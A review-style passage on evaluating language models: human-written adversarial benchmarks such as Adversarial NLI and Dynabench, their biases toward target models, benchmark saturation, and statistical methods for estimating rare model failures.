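On earlier contrast sets that experts wrote by hand, accuracy fell by an average of 9.8 points, and models were right on both versions about 64.1% of the time. Wu and colleagues describe the drops as similar, which is reasonable for sentiment and duplicate questions, but the drop for inference was about twice the expert average.

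The researchers chose variants for their diversity, not because a particular model had failed on them. This makes the drop a fairer measure than the success rate of an adversarial search. It still doesn't measure the failure rate on ordinary text, because the set leaves out every edit that preserves the label.

### Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built a benchmark by having people write inference items against a live model, then repeating the process with a stronger model. A round went as follows:

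1. A crowdworker received a passage and a label, such as "entailment", and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label but might fool the model.
2. The worker saw the model's answer immediately and kept trying until it failed, with up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds.
3. Two other people checked each apparent failure, and a third settled any disagreement.
4. The researchers set aside some of the verified failures as a test set. They used the rest of the data, including the attempts that had not fooled the model, to train the model for the next round.

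One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

| Round | Target model | Verified error rate | Average attempts | Average time per verified example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
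| 2 | RoBERTa, with training data from round 1 | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with training data from rounds 1 and 2 | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

The third round added passages from news, fiction and other sources, which may be why the error rate rose slightly. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.92%. Over all three rounds, the error rate was 18.54% before checking and 9.52% after, so the checkers confirmed about half of the apparent failures.

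These error rates are for sentences that people wrote to cause errors, not for ordinary text. Nie and colleagues suggest using the rates to compare models, as long as the writers' skill and the difficulty of the passages stay the same.

The test sets contain only verified failures, so BERT scored 0% on the first one by design, although guessing would give about 33%. After training on data from all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets, compared with 92.6% on SNLI.

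The benchmark stayed difficult for years. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that even the largest models it tested scored no more than 70%, though this doesn't show how well the newer models that have replaced them do. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) notes that copies of some items had turned up in language models' training data, but *Lost in Inference* found that such leaks had little effect on the inference benchmarks it studied.

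Some errors on inference benchmarks may come from disputed labels. When *Lost in Inference* replaced the official labels with the majority view of 100 annotators, 25% of the labels changed in a subset of SNLI and 32% in a subset of MultiNLI. The paper didn't relabel Adversarial NLI, whose deliberately tricky items could have the same problem.

### Dynabench

Meta's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a platform for writing adversarial examples, in September 2020. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), how easily people can fool a model indicates its quality better than a static benchmark does.

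Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, reported these results for the first four tasks:

| Task | Verified error rate | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Inference | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |

Kiela and colleagues caution that the rates aren't necessarily comparable across tasks, because the interfaces and target models differed. The method of counting can also change the rate greatly within a single task. The inference task began with the 169,265 examples in Adversarial NLI, which has a verified error rate of 9.52%, and added only about 1,000 more. Even if the model had failed on every new example, the combined rate would be about 10%, not the reported 33.24%. The two papers must have counted the examples or the errors differently.

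For the hate speech task, trained analysts wrote the examples. In the last three rounds, they also made small edits to about half of their entries to flip the label. Training on the failures also helped on a fixed test. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and did better than the models tested in the HateCheck paper.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, took over Facebook Research's Dynabench and counted more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples on the platform. *Dynatask* (2022) describes research that grew out of the platform, including DynaSent, a difficult sentiment dataset later used to evaluate AdaTest. These projects show that the platform produced useful data, but not that its error rates measured quality better than ordinary benchmark scores.

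### Tests written against one model

Suppose two models each fail on 10% of inputs, but never on the same ones. A benchmark made only from the first model's failures would score the first model at 0% and the second at 100%, although they are equally accurate. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) warns that such benchmarks reward developers for building models that make different mistakes, even if those models make as many.

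Such a benchmark can also leave out skills that the first model has mastered. For example, if that model never fails on simple negation, the benchmark may not test it, and a new model that handles it badly would lose no points.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of target model matters. They used a program to filter existing benchmarks instead of having people write new items. The program represents each item as numbers taken from a chosen model, trains many simple classifiers on those numbers, and removes the items that most of them get right, repeating this until few easy items remain. The researchers filtered four datasets with each of 18 models, then tested all 18 on what was left.

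Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% after the set was filtered with one of the strongest models. The models' rankings also depended on which model was used for filtering. When a model was tested on a set filtered with the same pretrained model, its rank almost always fell, often by several places, and never rose.

Human annotators also disagreed more often about the remaining items, so comparisons between models depended heavily on disputed labels. Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for some of the unstable rankings. The models' scores on the inference data were close together and not far above guessing, so a few more correct answers could move a model up several places.

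The evidence on tests that people wrote is weaker. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa, which the writers had tried to fool, scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues could make this comparison for only two target models, BERT and RoBERTa, and say they can't draw strong conclusions from it.

*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) suggests that writers explore many kinds of reasoning at first but eventually concentrate on those that fool the target model. If the model is weak on numbers, for instance, they may write many questions about numbers.

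Kiela and colleagues recommend having people write test examples against several kinds of model at once, so that the tests depend less on any one model. They also recommend keeping good static tests and the examples from earlier rounds, and adding ordinary text. They acknowledge that nobody can write examples against models that don't exist yet.

Nie and colleagues had already used groups of models in their last two rounds, with a randomly chosen member answering each of the writers' attempts to fool the model. The groups still scored below chance on the resulting tests, so the writers had found weaknesses that the members shared. But the members were all versions of RoBERTa that differed only in their random seeds, so the result doesn't show that other kinds of model share those weaknesses.

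Bowman and Dahl suggest holding adversarial competitions alongside ordinary benchmarks. The organisers would measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. This removes the advantage of a model that merely makes different mistakes, because testers search for each model's own failures. For a fair comparison, the testers would need similar skill and the same amount of time with each system.

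Another objection is that adversarial examples cost more to collect. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues expect the cost to rise as models become harder to fool, but argue that a harder benchmark may be worth the extra cost if it stays useful for longer.

### Training on the failures

Kaushik and colleagues found that, after a single round, models trained on questions that had fooled another model did better on other adversarial tests but usually did worse across 12 other question-answering datasets. For RoBERTa, the gains on the adversarial tests were 6.2 to 9.3 percentage points over training on ordinary questions. If the failures people find covered most of what a model gets wrong, training on them should have improved performance on the other datasets too.

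In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether more rounds would help. They ran 20 rounds of an inference task based on ten passages, collecting 550 hypotheses per round from each of three groups. One group wrote without a model, another against a fixed model, and the third against a model retrained after every round. To compare the results, researchers wrote 1,000 test items about the same passages without a model and removed 21 with unclear labels.

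Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's data made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. The third group's sentences were also more varied and contained fewer shortcuts. This suggests that one round covers too little and that many rounds can cover much more. But the training and test items came from the same ten passages, so it is uncertain how many rounds a broader task would need.

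### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and classified nearly half of them as saturated. They measured saturation with the index

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference. A value near 1 means that the difference between the models is small compared with the uncertainty.

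The share of benchmarks classified as saturated depends on how the researchers calculated that uncertainty. They used the square root of the number of test items instead of the number itself, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate. For a benchmark of 1,000 items with scores of 90% and 87%, this gives an index of 0.87, which they classify as high. Using all 1,000 items would give 0.01, which they classify as low. When they switched to the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order of the benchmarks remained similar. The finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore more reliable than the overall share.

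Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test items private didn't prevent saturation, even though private items are less likely to leak into training data. But only four of the 60 benchmarks kept their items private, too few to settle the question.

High scores also make small improvements hard to measure. Going from 80% to 81% removes 5% of a model's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting the second improvement takes about 100 times as many items. The standard error formula for two independent scores gives closer to 12 times as many, because the gap is ten times smaller but the scores also vary less. By either estimate, a benchmark of a few thousand items would probably be too small to detect the second improvement.

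Models' answers can still be informative after benchmark scores no longer distinguish the models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a new model's correct answers to easy items could be used to predict its performance on hard ones. A language model compared pairs of transcripts, and the researchers used the results to estimate each model's ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than when they assumed that each new model was as capable as the average earlier one.

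The method was less reliable in other periods. In maths and science, it did no better than that assumption in four of the ten periods tested, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. Because it estimates general ability, it also doesn't identify the inputs on which a model will fail.

No study appears to have given people or adaptive programs the same budget as a fixed suite and compared the failures each finds in models from 2025 or 2026. Automated auditors such as Petri do test current models, but their results don't include this comparison. A fair comparison would have people check every reported failure without knowing which method found it, and would count distinct kinds of failure as well as individual ones.

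### Estimating rare failures

A test with no failures can still contain information about risk. A prompt that produced an acceptable answer once might produce a bad one in one run out of 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to estimate the risk from many more prompts than they had tested:

1. For each test prompt, they measured the probability $p$ that the model would show the unwanted behaviour.
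2. They converted each probability to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$.
3. They took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare it was among the prompts.
4. They extended the line to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have a failure probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so it predicts a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 prompts and about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%, for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

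In many experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of a specific output from the model's probabilities for each token. This is much faster than sampling, but testers can't do it if the model returns only text.

One set of experiments on requests that a model should refuse used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50, so some of the others must have been far off. The predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

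The line depends on only ten prompts, so a different test set can give a different forecast. The method also assumes the test prompts resemble those in real use. If users ask about something the test left out, the forecast won't include that risk.

Other methods estimate the chance of a rare output from a single prompt. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that ordinary sampling takes $1/\mu$ runs on average to produce an output with probability $\mu$, so a one-in-a-billion output takes an average of a billion runs.

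Testers can reduce the number of samples needed by dividing the path to a failure into stages. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. If 1% of answers begin in a way that can lead to a failure, and 1% of those go on to fail, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester would expect only 0.2 failures in 2,000 ordinary samples. If the tester instead sampled 1,000 beginnings and then 1,000 continuations of the risky ones, they would expect about ten risky beginnings and ten failures, and could multiply the two rates to estimate the overall rate.

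*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that regularly moves its remaining samples towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The method estimates this likelihood from the model's internal representations, so it needs more than black-box access. On safety-related tasks, Liu and colleagues found it more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

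It's also hard to tell which estimate is best when the true probability is tiny. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and proposes a scoring rule for comparing estimates. Underestimates can hide real failures, and overestimates can waste testers' time.

Someone has to define the failure before using any of these methods, and interactive probing can help. Once a tester has described a pattern, researchers can look for it in a random sample of real inputs and measure how often it causes a failure.
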